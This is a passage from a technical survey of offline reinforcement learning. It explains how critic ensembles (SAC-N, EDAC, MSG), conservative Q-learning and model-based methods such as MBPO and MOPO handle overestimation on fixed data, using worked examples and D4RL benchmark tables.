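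Taking the lower of two critics' estimates, as SAC does, is usually not enough on fixed data. In *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, An, Moon and colleagues (2021) ran ordinary SAC on 18 datasets from D4RL, a standard offline benchmark. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert trained online, SAC averaged 16.2. Behaviour cloning, which imitates the recorded actions, averaged 49.9. SAC did well on some HalfCheetah datasets and beat every other method on one of them.

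### Staying close to the data, or lowering values away from it

Most early offline methods keep the policy close to the one that collected the data, for instance by penalizing the actor when its actions differ from the recorded ones. The actor then has less chance to exploit the critic's errors. But when the data are mediocre, this constraint tends to keep the policy mediocre too. Many of these methods also need an accurate model of the data-collecting policy, which is hard to learn when the data come from several sources.

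Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar and colleagues introduced, changes the critic instead. It trains the critic to minimize

α · (average Q of the policy's actions − average Q of the recorded actions) + ½ · average of (Q(s, a) − y)²,

where y is the usual target and α sets the strength of the penalty. If the critic is a table, setting the derivative to zero gives

Q(s, a) = y − α · (π(a | s) / p(a | s) − 1),

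where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes the action and p(a | s) is its frequency in the data. Suppose the log contains left turns 90% of the time and right turns 10%, while the current policy chooses each half the time. With α = 1, CQL lowers the value of turning right by 4 and raises the value of turning left by 0.44. The policy's average value falls by 1.78.

CQL can therefore overestimate a single common action while underestimating the policy as a whole. Kumar and colleagues proved that, with a large enough α, the policy's estimated value is at most its true value in every state in the data, with high probability. The required α shrinks as the dataset grows. Their basic proof covers tabular settings where every action appears in the data, and they extend it to some kinds of function approximation. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that the penalty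 should fall mostly on unfamiliar actions because the ordinary training error "anchors" the values of the recorded ones.

An and colleagues object that both approaches discourage unfamiliar actions, whether they are good or bad. A network may be able to predict the value of some of these actions well, and avoiding them wastes its ability to generalize. They wanted a penalty that depends on how uncertain the critics are.

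### The minimum over N critics

SAC-N is SAC with N critics instead of two. All N critics train towards the same target, which uses the lowest of their N estimates for the next state. The actor also trains on the lowest of the N estimates, whereas REDQ's actor uses the average.

As shown in the first section, the lowest of N Gaussian estimates is on average c_N standard deviations below their mean, and c_N grows slowly with N. The minimum over SAC-N's critics therefore approximates a lower confidence bound, and adding critics lowers that bound. Online methods such as OAC use an upper bound to seek out uncertain actions, but an offline agent can't try those actions and learn from the results, so it has reason to avoid them.

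Taking the lowest estimate works only if the critics disagree more about unfamiliar actions than about recorded ones. An and colleagues tested this by training ten critics on a HalfCheetah dataset and measuring the penalty, which is the average estimate minus the lowest. Throughout training, the penalty was much larger for random actions than for actions of the data-collecting policy, and the gap widened as they added critics. Training pulls all the critics towards the same targets on recorded actions but doesn't make them agree on other actions.

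The measurement is of disagreement among the critics rather than their error, so it can't show whether the penalty was large enough to offset the overestimation. Random actions are also an easy test, because most of them are far from the data. A trained actor can choose an action only slightly different from a recorded one, where the critics may still agree.

### Results against CQL

D4RL's datasets for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d come from policies of different quality. "Medium" data come from a policy about a third as good as the expert, and "replay" data come from the full range of policies an agent went through during training. The table shows six of the 18 datasets and the overall average, with four runs per method. EDAC is An and colleagues' refinement of SAC-N.

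| Dataset | Behaviour cloning | SAC | CQL | SAC-N | EDAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, random | 2.2 | 29.7 | 31.3 | 28.0 | 28.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 43.2 | 55.2 | 46.9 | 67.5 | 65.9 |
| Hopper, medium | 54.1 | 0.8 | 61.9 | 100.3 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, medium replay | 16.6 | 7.4 | 86.3 | 101.8 | 101.0 |
| Walker2d, medium | 70.9 | −0.3 | 79.5 | 87.9 | 92.5 |
| Walker2d, expert | 108.7 | 0.7 | 109.3 | 107.4 | 115.1 |
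| Average of all 18 | 49.9 | 16.2 | 73.7 | 84.5 | 85.2 |

SAC-N's gains were largest on mediocre data, since imitation already works on expert data and leaves little room for improvement. On the medium datasets, SAC-N's policies also chose a wider range of actions than CQL's, as An and colleagues had hoped.

The CQL scores come from An and colleagues' own runs. Kumar and colleagues had reported CQL scores of 86.6 on the Hopper medium data, before an update to the D4RL datasets, and 121.6 on the Walker2d expert data. SAC-N's lead over CQL on Hopper medium is 38 points using An and colleagues' CQL score and 14 points using the one Kumar and colleagues reported.

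CQL did not benefit from a larger ensemble. On the Hopper medium data, its score fell from 61.9 with two critics to 43.7 with 100, perhaps because taking the minimum over more critics added pessimism when CQL's own penalty was already strong enough.

SAC-N scored 9.5 on a dataset of people using a robotic hand to align a pen, well below behaviour cloning at 25.8 and CQL at 35.2. The dataset contains only 25 demonstrations, about 5,000 steps.

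### Why Hopper needed hundreds of critics

An and colleagues used 10 critics on HalfCheetah and 20 on most Walker2d datasets, but 200 or 500 on Hopper. Five or fewer would have been enough for the replay datasets. On the Hopper medium data, the score was 7.3 with 50 critics and 100.3 with 500. Going from 50 to 500 critics raises c_N by only about a third, so that increase seems unlikely to explain the whole difference. The spread that c_N multiplies must also have been too small.

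An and colleagues looked for the cause in the critics' gradients with respect to the action. Each critic's gradient points in the direction in action space where its value estimate rises fastest. On the Hopper medium data, returns were low when all the critics' gradients pointed in nearly the same direction, as measured by the angle between the least aligned pair. That angle tends to grow as critics are added because there are more pairs, so the correlation alone is weak evidence that alignment causes low returns.

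Their Proposition 1 shows why alignment would matter. Assume that all critics agree on the value of a recorded action a and that their estimates are linear close to it. If the agent moves a distance k from a in direction w, critic j's estimate becomes

Q_j(s, a + k·w) = Q(s, a) + k · (w · g_j),

where g_j is its gradient, scaled to length 1. The critics can now disagree only through the term w · g_j, which measures how far each arrow points along w.

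Let 1 − ε be the cosine of the angle between the least aligned pair. The variance of the arrows, summed over all directions, is 1 minus the squared length of their average, which is at most ε(N − 1)/N. With d action dimensions, this total divides among d perpendicular directions, so at least one of them gets no more than an equal share. In that direction,

variance of the estimates ≤ k² · ε · (N − 1) / (N · d).

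As ε approaches zero, so does the variance. The lowest estimate then equals the average, and the penalty vanishes.

For example, suppose an action consists of two torques, drawn as a point on a plane. Three critics value a recorded action at 10, and their gradients, each of length 1, point right, 10 degrees above right and 10 degrees below right. If the agent moves the action up by 2, the estimates become 10.35, 10 and 9.65, so the minimum is 0.35 below the average. If it moves the action right by 2, they become 12, 11.97 and 11.97, so the minimum is only about 0.01 below the average, even though the new action isn't in the data and the increase may be an artefact of extrapolation.

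In this example, the critics agree most in the direction that looks most attractive, which is where the actor will go. This is exact for two critics whose arrows have equal length, because the lower estimate rises fastest in the direction halfway between the arrows, and the two estimates are identical in that direction. An actor that follows the lower estimate therefore begins by moving where the penalty is zero.

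In the notation of the first section, when the critics' gradients are aligned, the shared error b can grow with distance from the data while the individual errors u_i stay small. Adding equally aligned critics does little, because for a given ε the bound is almost the same for 50 critics as for 500. A larger ensemble helps by including a few critics whose gradients point in other directions, and getting these by chance takes many random initializations.

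### EDAC's diversity term

EDAC (ensemble-diversified actor-critic) trains the critics to have different gradients. To the training loss it adds

η / (N − 1) · (sum of g_i · g_j over all pairs of different critics),

calculated at the recorded actions. The product g_i · g_j is 1 when two arrows coincide and −1 when they point in opposite directions, so reducing the sum pushes the arrows apart. Ideally, EDAC would maximize the variance in whichever direction has the least. This is expensive to compute, so it maximizes the total over all directions instead. If the arrows end up evenly spread, every direction gets an equal share.

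In the two-torque example, evenly spread arrows would be 120 degrees apart. The table compares the lowest of the three estimates after a step of length 2 from the recorded action, whose value is 10.

| Direction of the step | Aligned gradients | Evenly spread gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 11.97 | 9.00 |
| Up or down | 9.65 | 8.27 |
| Left | 8.00 | 8.00 |

With spread gradients, every step away from the recorded action lowers the minimum estimate, so the actor stays at that action. But the three gradients now cancel, so the average estimate no longer indicates which direction is better. The actor would not move right even if that were an improvement.

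An and colleagues tested the diversity term on Hopper with 50 critics, changing only its weight η.

| Hopper dataset | η = 0 | η = 1 | η = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25.3 | 6.7 | 1.9 |
| Medium | 7.3 | 101.6 | 75.5 |
| Expert | 2.3 | 110.1 | 109.9 |
| Medium-expert mixture | 46.9 | 110.7 | 109.8 |
| Medium replay | 100.9 | 101.0 | 20.6 |
| Full replay | 105.6 | 105.4 | 106.3 |

This is the best evidence for their explanation, since the number of critics stays the same. On the medium and expert data, the term raises performance from failure to near-expert. It makes little difference at η = 1 on the replay data, where the recorded actions are varied enough to constrain the critics. On random data it lowers performance at every strength they tested, and they switched it off there for their main results. The example suggests this is because an agent that learns from poor actions has to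 move away from them, and diverse gradients discourage that.

An and colleagues write that EDAC needs fewer than 50 critics on Hopper, but their main runs used 50 there and 10 on the other two robots. EDAC's average score over the 18 datasets was about the same as SAC-N's. On the 25 pen demonstrations, EDAC scored 52.1, compared with 9.5 for SAC-N.

The EDAC paper also tested the more obvious approach of rewarding disagreement between the critics' estimates for recorded actions. On the Walker2d expert data, this gave returns between 20 and 511, compared with 5,236 for EDAC. With a weak reward for disagreement, the value estimates exploded. With the strongest reward, the standard deviation between critics was 15.1 for random actions but also 10.6 for recorded ones, so taking the minimum penalized both heavily. EDAC's standard deviations were 10.5 and 1.2, because diversifying the critics'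 gradients lets them agree at a recorded action and disagree as soon as the action changes.

Large ensembles take less time to train than their size suggests, because a graphics processor can evaluate all the critics in parallel. In An and colleagues' tests on Hopper, 1,000 updates took 21 seconds for SAC, 31 for EDAC, 38 for CQL and 44 for SAC-N with 500 critics. SAC-N used almost three times as much memory as EDAC. EDAC loses its advantage over SAC-N when SAC-N needs only a few critics. For *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) rewrote both algorithms for speed. On HalfCheetah, their version of EDAC took 21 minutes and their version of SAC-N took 8.

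### Ensembles as uncertainty sets

Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, criticize taking the minimum over critics separately for each action. They consider tasks with a few discrete actions, where each critic produces a list of values for a state, one per action. An uncertainty set contains the lists that the designer regards as plausible, and the agent evaluates its policy using the list in the set that gives the policy the lowest value.

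They prove that SAC-N corresponds to a box-shaped set of possible action values, in which every action can take its lowest value at the same time. Suppose one critic values left at 10 and right at 2, and another values left at 2 and right at 10. For a policy that chooses each action half the time, SAC-N takes the lowest value of each action and gets 2, although both critics value the policy at 6. The policy's lowest value over the convex hull of the critics' value lists, the smallest convex set that contains both, is also 6.

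Their third option is an ellipsoid around the average list. A policy's value is then the ensemble mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, as in a lower confidence bound, but here the standard deviation measures how much the critics disagree about the policy as a whole. The multiple is just large enough for the ellipsoid to contain a chosen share of the critics' lists, in this case 90%.

Chenreddy and Delage tested these sets on datasets of different sizes. A score of 100 means performance equal to that of a reference policy, which for RiverSwim is the optimal policy.

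| Task and amount of data | SAC-N (box) | Convex hull | Ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim, 10 steps per state | 47 | 58 | 60 |
| RiverSwim, 1,000 steps per state | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| CartPole, 1,000 steps | 76 | 74 | 79 |
| CartPole, 100,000 steps | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| LunarLander, 1,000 steps | 69 | 74 | 97 |
| LunarLander, 100,000 steps | 98 | 100 | 104 |

The shape of the set matters most when data are scarce, but it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the shape rather than the amount of pessimism. The box contains the convex hull, for example, so it is always at least as pessimistic. SAC-N might also have done better with fewer critics. An ellipsoid that covered all the critics' lists scored 55 on the smallest RiverSwim dataset, five points below the 90% version, which suggests that the amount of pessimism mattered too.

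Chenreddy and Delage also replaced the ensemble with an epinet, a single network that takes a random input and gives a different estimate for each draw. On LunarLander, it matched the ensemble's ellipsoid with 1,000 steps of data, and one round of training took 0.10 seconds instead of 0.56. It also beat SAC-N on all five Atari games. CQL did too, so SAC-N's lead over CQL on D4RL doesn't carry over to these games. None of the experiments used continuous actions, so they don't show whether a different set would help with the aligned gradients on Hopper.

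An uncertainty set built from critics still depends on their disagreement, so it shrinks to a single point when they all make the same mistake. *UNIQ* (2026) describes ensemble disagreement as a reliable signal of unfamiliar data, but calibrates it because its scale differs between tasks. Aligned gradients are a harder problem, because rescaling a near-zero disagreement leaves it near zero. *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses the spread between critics as a penalty, but focuses more on the computation that ordinary ensembles require.

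### Choosing N without a simulator

A designer who can't test policies in the environment has no direct way to learn that HalfCheetah needs 10 critics and Hopper needs 500. Jackson and colleagues argue that much offline research avoids this difficulty by tuning on online test runs, often without reporting how many. They compared ten algorithms, including SAC-N, EDAC and CQL, on nine datasets with an explicit budget for these runs. They trained policies with each algorithm, using settings drawn at random from a fixed range. A bandit algorithm then chose among eight of these policies, using the return of one episode at a time.

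No algorithm did well on every dataset. The strongest overall were ReBRAC and implicit Q-learning (IQL). ReBRAC had the top score at some budget on five datasets, and IQL on four. Both stay close to the data. ReBRAC adds an imitation penalty to TD3, and IQL imitates recorded actions, giving more weight to those with high estimated value. Ensembles can still help such methods. *SALE-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Q-Networks* (2025), which combines 10 or 20 critics with an imitation term, reports that removing the ensemble significantly worsened performance.

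Jackson and colleagues also found a form of the optimizer's curse in the tuning itself. Some of ReBRAC's policies for the Hopper medium data had a mediocre average return but occasionally scored higher than the consistently better ones. During the first few test episodes, the bandit was more likely to prefer one of these mediocre policies when it tried more policies.

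## MSG: how a shared pessimistic target can become optimistic

In TD3, SAC-N and EDAC, all the critics train towards a shared target, which includes the pessimistic estimate for the next state. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) showed that such a target can raise some of the values it is meant to lower. The paper's algorithm, MSG (Model Standard-deviation Gradients), gives each critic its own target and applies pessimism only when it updates the actor.

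### Two places for the penalty

Let m be the average of the critics' estimates and d their standard deviation. With a shared target, every critic trains towards

y = r + γ · [m(s′, a′) − d(s′, a′)],

where a′ is the policy's action in the next state. (SAC-N uses the lowest estimate instead of m − d.) With independent targets, critic i trains towards

yᵢ = r + γ · Qᵢ(s′, a′)

and never uses the other critics' estimates. In both cases the actor trains on the lower confidence bound, m − d.

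An independent critic can overestimate as much as any single critic, because its target contains no pessimistic correction. The only protection against overestimation is the critics' disagreement when the actor learns from their estimates.

### What the theorem compares

Theorem 3.1 in the paper gives the two lower bounds after many rounds of training on fixed data. It assumes a fixed policy and infinitely wide neural networks that differ only in their random starting weights. In that limit, a formula describes exactly how a fitted network generalizes. It has four ingredients:

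- R lists the recorded rewards.
- C is a matrix with a row for each next action (what the policy would do in a recorded next state) and a column for each recorded action. Each entry is the change in the estimate for the next action when the target for the recorded action rises by 1.
- e lists what a critic's random starting weights still contribute to its estimates for the next actions after it has fitted the data.
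- B = 1 + γC + γ²C² + … + γᵗCᵗ carries an effect back through time, one step for each power of C.

Apart from a term that shrinks to zero, the lower bounds for the next actions are

independent targets: B·C·R − √E[(B·e)²]

shared target: B·C·R − B·√E[e²]

where E averages over the random starting weights, and the square and the root apply to each entry separately. The term B·C·R is what the critics would estimate on average without any pessimism. The rest is the penalty.

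With independent targets, B propagates each critic's deviation through time, and the formula then computes the spread across critics. The penalty is this spread, so it can't be negative. With a shared target, the formula computes the spread first and then multiplies it by B, which can have negative entries because C can. When those entries multiply large enough spreads, the penalty becomes negative and the intended lower bound exceeds the average.

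The derivation also shows that, under a shared target, the spread between critics is √E[e²] after every round, so their disagreement reflects only how loosely the data determine that one estimate. Uncertainty about later steps enters through the target, which moves all the critics together, but independent critics disagree about an action if they disagree about what follows it. Chenreddy and Delage note a more extreme problem with their own shared target, which generalizes SAC-N's. Without early stopping or other regularization, the best fit can collapse all the estimates to a single point, which leaves no disagreement to penalize.

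### A two-step example

Linear extrapolation shows how an entry of C can be negative. Suppose a critic fits a line through the targets for two recorded actions, X at position 0 and W at position 1, and extrapolates to an action Y at position 2. Its estimate for Y is twice the target for W minus the target for X. The weight on X's target is negative because raising the line at X while holding it fixed at W lowers it at Y. If the target for W is 10, the estimate for Y is 20 minus the target for X.

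Action X gives zero reward and leads to a state where the policy takes action Z. Two critics estimate Z's value at 15 and 5, so the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 5. Their initial weights also add 1 to the first critic's estimate for Y and subtract 1 from the second's. With γ = 0.9, the two methods give the following results.

| | Shared target | Independent targets |
|---|---|---|
| Target for X | 0.9 × (10 − 5) = 4.5 for both | 13.5 and 4.5 |
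| Estimates for Y | 16.5 and 14.5 | 7.5 and 14.5 |
| Average for Y | 15.5 | 11 |
| Standard deviation for Y | 1 | 3.5 |
| Lower bound for Y | 14.5 | 7.5 |

Without pessimism, the average estimate for Y is 11. The shared target produces a "lower" bound 3.5 above that, because its penalty is 1 + 0.9 × (−1) × 5 = −3.5. Pessimism about Z lowers the target for X, and because of the line's tilt, a lower target for X raises the estimate for Y. With independent targets, the tilt reverses which critic is higher, but the critics still disagree, so the penalty is +3.5.

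"Optimistic" here means above the critics' average, which may itself be wrong. If Y's true value is 5, both bounds are too high. The error that all critics share is in B·C·R, which is the same in both formulas, so independent targets don't remove it.

### How easily the bonus appears

To check whether the bonus occurs only with infinitely wide networks, Ghasemipour and colleagues simulated linear critics, for which the same formulas hold. Each run had 25 recorded steps with random states and actions of 30 dimensions each, and γ was 0.5. After excluding runs in which training could diverge, they found a bonus for at least one state-action pair in 221 of 1,000 runs. This shows that the bonus is easy to construct, but it doesn't estimate how often the bonus occurs in practice, because the states were unrelated from one step to the next and a single pair out of 25 was enough for a run to count.

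Ghasemipour and colleagues found no such failure in a second toy problem. An agent moves steadily right along a line towards a reward, and the data have a gap in the middle. Critics should be uncertain to the left of the gap, because the agent still has to cross it, and fairly certain to the right. Independent critics showed this pattern, and shared targets gave much the same lower bounds.

The MSG paper also compares networks of different widths on this problem. As the networks approached the infinite width assumed by the theorem, their disagreement became very small and lost the sensible pattern seen in narrower networks. Very wide networks kept the pattern when their weights were scaled differently, in a way that lets them learn features from the data. The theorem therefore identifies a possible failure of shared targets, but its account of uncertainty doesn't fully apply to the networks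 people train.

### MSG on the ant mazes

MSG trains N separate critics, each with its own target network. The actor maximizes the critics' average estimate minus a multiple of their standard deviation. On D4RL this multiple is 4 or 8, which is a heavy penalty, since the lowest of 64 Gaussian estimates is only about 2.3 standard deviations below the average. However, MSG subtracts the penalty once, when it updates the actor, rather than at every step of bootstrapping.

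The hardest test was D4RL's set of ant mazes, in which a four-legged robot must walk from one corner to the opposite one. The data contain many walks along other routes, so the agent must combine pieces of them. It gets a reward of 1 near the goal and 0 elsewhere, so the score is the percentage of successful attempts. The table gives MSG's average over five runs with the best settings for each dataset, next to the published scores of CQL and implicit Q-learning (IQL), the previous best.

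| Dataset | CQL | IQL | MSG, 4 critics | MSG, 64 critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 74.0 | 87.5 | 98.6 | 97.8 |
| Small maze, diverse | 84.0 | 62.2 | 76.6 | 81.8 |
| Medium maze, play | 61.2 | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| Medium maze, diverse | 53.7 | 70.0 | 83.0 | 88.6 |
| Large maze, play | 15.8 | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| Large maze, diverse | 14.9 | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

On the large mazes, scores rose clearly with the number of critics, and small ensembles were more sensitive to settings. Ghasemipour and colleagues then changed two lines of code to replace the independent targets with shared ones, using either the lower confidence bound or the minimum. Both versions failed completely on the medium and large mazes, whether they used 4 critics or 64.

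The results on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d were less one-sided. With four critics, the shared lower confidence bound did worse than a single critic, but the shared minimum matched MSG. According to an appendix of the MSG paper, however, both shared versions did much worse than MSG. With 64 critics, the shared minimum's performance dropped significantly on 7 of the 12 datasets, while MSG did about as well as it had with four.

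### Too optimistic or too pessimistic?

These results seem to conflict with those of SAC-N, which takes a shared minimum over up to 500 critics and does well on the same three robots. Tuning may explain part of the difference, because An and colleagues chose the number of critics for each dataset, and a fixed 64 may be too many for some. *Q-Ensemble for Offline RL* (2022) supports this view of ensemble size. In one comparison, its version of SAC-N, which trains on larger batches of experience, scored 126 with ten critics, while ordinary SAC-N scored 122 with 50.

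Tuning hasn't made shared targets work on the mazes. *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2023) reports failing to score above zero there with SAC-N or EDAC. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which introduced ReBRAC, also lists both at zero on the medium and large mazes, citing an earlier benchmark.

But failure on the mazes doesn't prove that the shared targets were optimistic. The same theorem predicts far too much pessimism when the entries of C are positive. Consider a long path on which each estimate simply follows the target one step ahead, so every weight is 1, and let the critics' deviations at different steps be independent with standard deviation σ. At γ = 0.99, the penalties are

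shared target: σ · (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 100σ

independent targets: σ · √(1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + …) ≈ 7σ.

Independent deviations partly cancel before MSG measures their spread, while a shared penalty adds up at every step. In a maze with one reward at the end of a long path, a penalty of 100σ could easily keep the policy from learning the route to the goal. The shared penalty may have been even larger in the experiments, because Ghasemipour and colleagues list only 4 and 8 as multipliers for the mazes. If the shared lower confidence bound also used them, its penalty on this path would be 400σ or 800σ, compared with 28σ or 57σ for MSG.

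Wen, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Uncertainty and Smoothness*, favour this explanation. They train ten critics, which share a minimum target on the three running robots and have independent targets on the mazes. They think shared targets are so pessimistic on the mazes that the agent avoids unfamiliar actions it needs. On the running robots, they think a good policy stays close enough to the data to avoid this problem. Their agent scored 61 and 65 on the two large-maze datasets before any online training, but it also used imitation and several smoothing penalties, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the targets.

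*ENOTO* (2023) offers indirect support from agents that keep learning online after offline training. In the online phase, taking the minimum over all critics was too conservative, and the plain average did poorly. Taking the lower estimate from each pair of critics and averaging over all pairs worked better. Chen and colleagues had tested this milder form of pessimism as a variant of REDQ.

A success rate of zero fits both explanations. Deciding between them would require comparing the critics' estimates on the mazes with the returns their policies earn, as Fujimoto and colleagues did for DDPG. The excess pessimism seems more likely to be the main cause, because it arises in the ordinary case, where a higher target raises nearby estimates, while the bonus requires negative weights on uncertain actions.

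### Critics with common layers

Sixty-four separate critics are expensive. MSG with 64 ran at 11% of the speed of a single critic, so Ghasemipour and colleagues also tried three cheaper designs from supervised learning:

- A multi-head ensemble shares every layer except the last, which outputs one estimate per member.
- A multi-input multi-output (MIMO) network takes N copies of the input at once and returns N estimates.
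- A batch ensemble shares the main weights of each layer, and each member rescales the layer's inputs and outputs with its own small set of numbers.

The multi-head version with 64 members ran at 88% of a single critic's speed. On the three running robots, the efficient ensembles were competitive, and batch ensembles did best. On the mazes, all three types of efficient ensemble were very unreliable and failed under most settings.

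A likely reason is that members with shared layers extrapolate from the same features and so make the same mistakes, which don't show up as disagreement. This is an inference, because the experiments measured success rather than shared error, but it is consistent with the Atari results, in which two Q-functions overestimated more when they shared layers. Reward models that start from the same pretrained network may have a similar problem.

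### Narrow data and the extra penalty

Separate critics weren't always enough, so MSG can also add a CQL-style penalty to each critic's loss. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that this could be necessary when the data is narrow, such as recordings of an expert only. Critics trained without examples of poor actions have no basis for predicting how poor those actions are, so their disagreement is a weak guide. The penalty could also be necessary for robots with chaotic dynamics, such as Hopper or Walker2d, where a small departure from the recorded behaviour can end in a fall.

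The penalty also helped on the mazes. Of the table's six results with 64 critics, only the one for the large maze's play dataset used no penalty, though the one for that maze's diverse dataset needed little. MSG also imitated the recorded actions for its first 50,000 training steps. Its success on the mazes therefore doesn't come from disagreement among the critics alone.

### Later results on the mazes

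*Entropy-regularized Diffusion Policy with Q-Ensembles for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that large ensembles also help a different kind of policy. The policy's average score on the four medium and large datasets rose steadily with the number of critics, from 56 with one to 74 with four and 85 with 64. MSG's average with 64 critics on the same four was 81. This test varied only the size of the ensemble, so it doesn't compare shared with independent targets.

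Other methods have come close to MSG's results without using ensemble disagreement. On the large maze's play dataset, ReBRAC scored 60.4, though its scores varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 26. The ReBRAC paper lists MSG at 64.3 on the same dataset, eight points below MSG's original result. "Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation" measures unfamiliarity by a trained network's error in predicting a fixed random network's output, and reports maze results on a par with ensembles. "Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation" (2024) makes a similar claim for a refinement of that method.

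Layer normalization is a competitive alternative to ensembles here as well. *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (2023) found that imitation penalties couldn't both stop value estimates from diverging and allow good performance on a large maze. Adding layer normalization to the critic gave consistently stable results there and an average score of 80.8 across the ant mazes. MSG's six scores with 64 critics average 83.6, but the comparison is only approximate because D4RL's maze datasets exist in several versions.

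## Pessimistic dynamics models and their failure under the true dynamics

An offline agent can learn a dynamics model from its dataset and train inside it, trying actions that the dataset lacks. Its policy can then exploit errors in the model as well as in a critic. Researchers countered this with ensembles that predicted dynamics rather than value, and later with penalties where the models were uncertain. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found evidence that on the standard benchmarks these penalties had mainly been compensating for errors in the critics. When a perfect model replaced the learned one, the penalties disappeared and the agents usually failed.

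### How a policy exploits a learned simulator

A dynamics model learns from recorded steps to predict the next state. Its training targets are observed states rather than estimates, so training involves no bootstrapping. Its predictions are usually good for states and actions like those in the data.

The agent then looks for the policy with the highest predicted return, and this search favours policies whose returns the model overestimates. If no robot in the log ever walked into the wall next to the charging point, and the model wrongly predicts that a robot can pass through it, the agent will learn to walk into the wall.

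*Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues, 2018) reports this effect, called model exploitation, on a simulated swimming robot. The researchers alternated between collecting real data, fitting a single neural network to it, and training the policy on the network's predictions. During each round of policy training, the predicted return rose while the real return fell.

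The usual checks against overfitting are not enough here. Held-out data come from the same distribution as the training data, so they are a poor test of the model in the states the policy moves towards, where data are scarce. Testing the policy from new starting states in the same model doesn't help much, because the same errors tend to recur.

### Ensembles without pessimism

Kurutach and colleagues' algorithm, ME-TRPO, trains several models on the same data, each with different starting weights and batch order. At every simulated step, it picks one model at random to predict the next state, so the policy can't rely on the errors of any one model. After every five policy updates, it checks the share of models in which the policy has improved. If that share falls below 70% and doesn't soon recover, the algorithm stops training the policy and collects more real data.

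Returns improved as the number of models rose from one to 20, most clearly on HalfCheetah and Ant. ME-TRPO matched the performance of model-free algorithms with about a hundredth of the data. How it combined the models also mattered. When Kurutach and colleagues simulated each step with the models' average or median prediction instead, returns on HalfCheetah fell late in training. When they used the same model for a whole episode, the policy could also exploit that model's errors.

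*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) introduced PETS, which distinguishes two sources of uncertainty. PETS trains five networks on different random resamples of the data, and each network predicts a Gaussian distribution for the next state. The width of each Gaussian represents randomness in the task, which remains no matter how much data the agent collects. Differences between the networks' predictions represent uncertainty due to limited data.

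At every step, PETS simulates many sequences of actions, chooses the one with the highest expected reward and carries out only its first action. It has no policy network. On HalfCheetah, it needed an eighth as much data as SAC.

Neither algorithm is pessimistic, because both train the policy to do well on average across the models and don't penalize an action just because the models disagree about it. They also keep collecting real data, which can correct a model's error after the policy has exploited it.

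### Short rollouts in MBPO

MBPO, the model-based method that REDQ matched without a model, limits how long the policy runs in the simulator. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) starts each simulated rollout from a real state in the replay buffer. It runs the current policy for k steps, with a randomly chosen ensemble member making each prediction, and then trains SAC on the simulated steps.

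Long rollouts are risky because prediction errors compound. If the policy is the one that collected the data, the guarantee for full-length rollouts is

true return ≥ return in the model − 2γ · r_max · ε / (1 − γ)²,

where r_max is the largest reward and ε is the model's error, measured as the largest difference between the predicted and true probabilities of any event. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and an error of 1%, the subtracted term is 198. No return can exceed 100, so the guarantee is empty.

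In the worst-case analysis of short rollouts, the best rollout length is k = 0, which means not using the model at all. Janner and colleagues then measured how quickly model errors grow as the policy moves away from the one that collected the data. The errors grew slowly enough, especially with more data, to justify rollouts of at least a few steps.

The best schedule on Hopper increased the rollout length k from 1 to 15 steps during training, though k = 1 kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse, even though the model was still accurate over that length, and at 500 steps the model was too inaccurate for effective learning. On Ant, MBPO's performance after 300,000 real steps matched SAC's after 3 million.

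Janner and colleagues also checked for model exploitation. On Hopper, the trained policy's returns in the model and in the real environment were highly correlated, and across all the robots the model tended to underestimate returns. Ensembles with short rollouts therefore seemed to leave little for a policy to exploit. But a k-step rollout contains no information about what happens after step k, so the critic has to estimate the value of the rest.

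### MOPO's uncertainty penalty

An offline agent can't collect new data to correct its model. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, first ran MBPO unchanged on 12 D4RL datasets. It averaged 23.5, compared with 4.1 for SAC. They then replaced the reward in the simulator with

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a),

where u(s, a) is an upper limit on the model's error and λ sets the strength of the penalty. MOPO also trains with SAC on short rollouts.

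The penalty comes from a bound on the return, which takes four steps to derive.

1. At each simulated step, the model may predict a next state that is worth more than the real one. Let G(s, a) be this difference, measured by the policy's true values.
2. The return in the model minus the true return equals γ times the expected discounted sum of G along the simulated path.
3. No value can exceed r_max/(1 − γ) in size, so G is at most r_max/(1 − γ) times the distance between the predicted and true distributions of the next state. If u is an upper limit on that distance, G is at most u · r_max/(1 − γ).
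4. Setting λ = γ · r_max/(1 − γ) therefore subtracts at least as much as the model's error can add. The penalized return can't exceed the true return.

It follows that the policy with the highest penalized return satisfies

true return of MOPO's policy ≥ true return of π − 2λ · U(π)

for every policy π, where U(π) is the discounted sum of u that π collects in the model. MOPO thus does nearly as well as any policy that stays where the model is accurate. Yu and colleagues add that with a perfect model and u = 0, it recovers the optimal policy.

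The theoretical penalty is very strong. With γ = 0.99 and a maximum reward of 1, λ is 99, so a model error of 0.01 subtracts 0.99 from the reward at each step, almost the entire maximum. Yu and colleagues therefore treat λ as a setting to tune.

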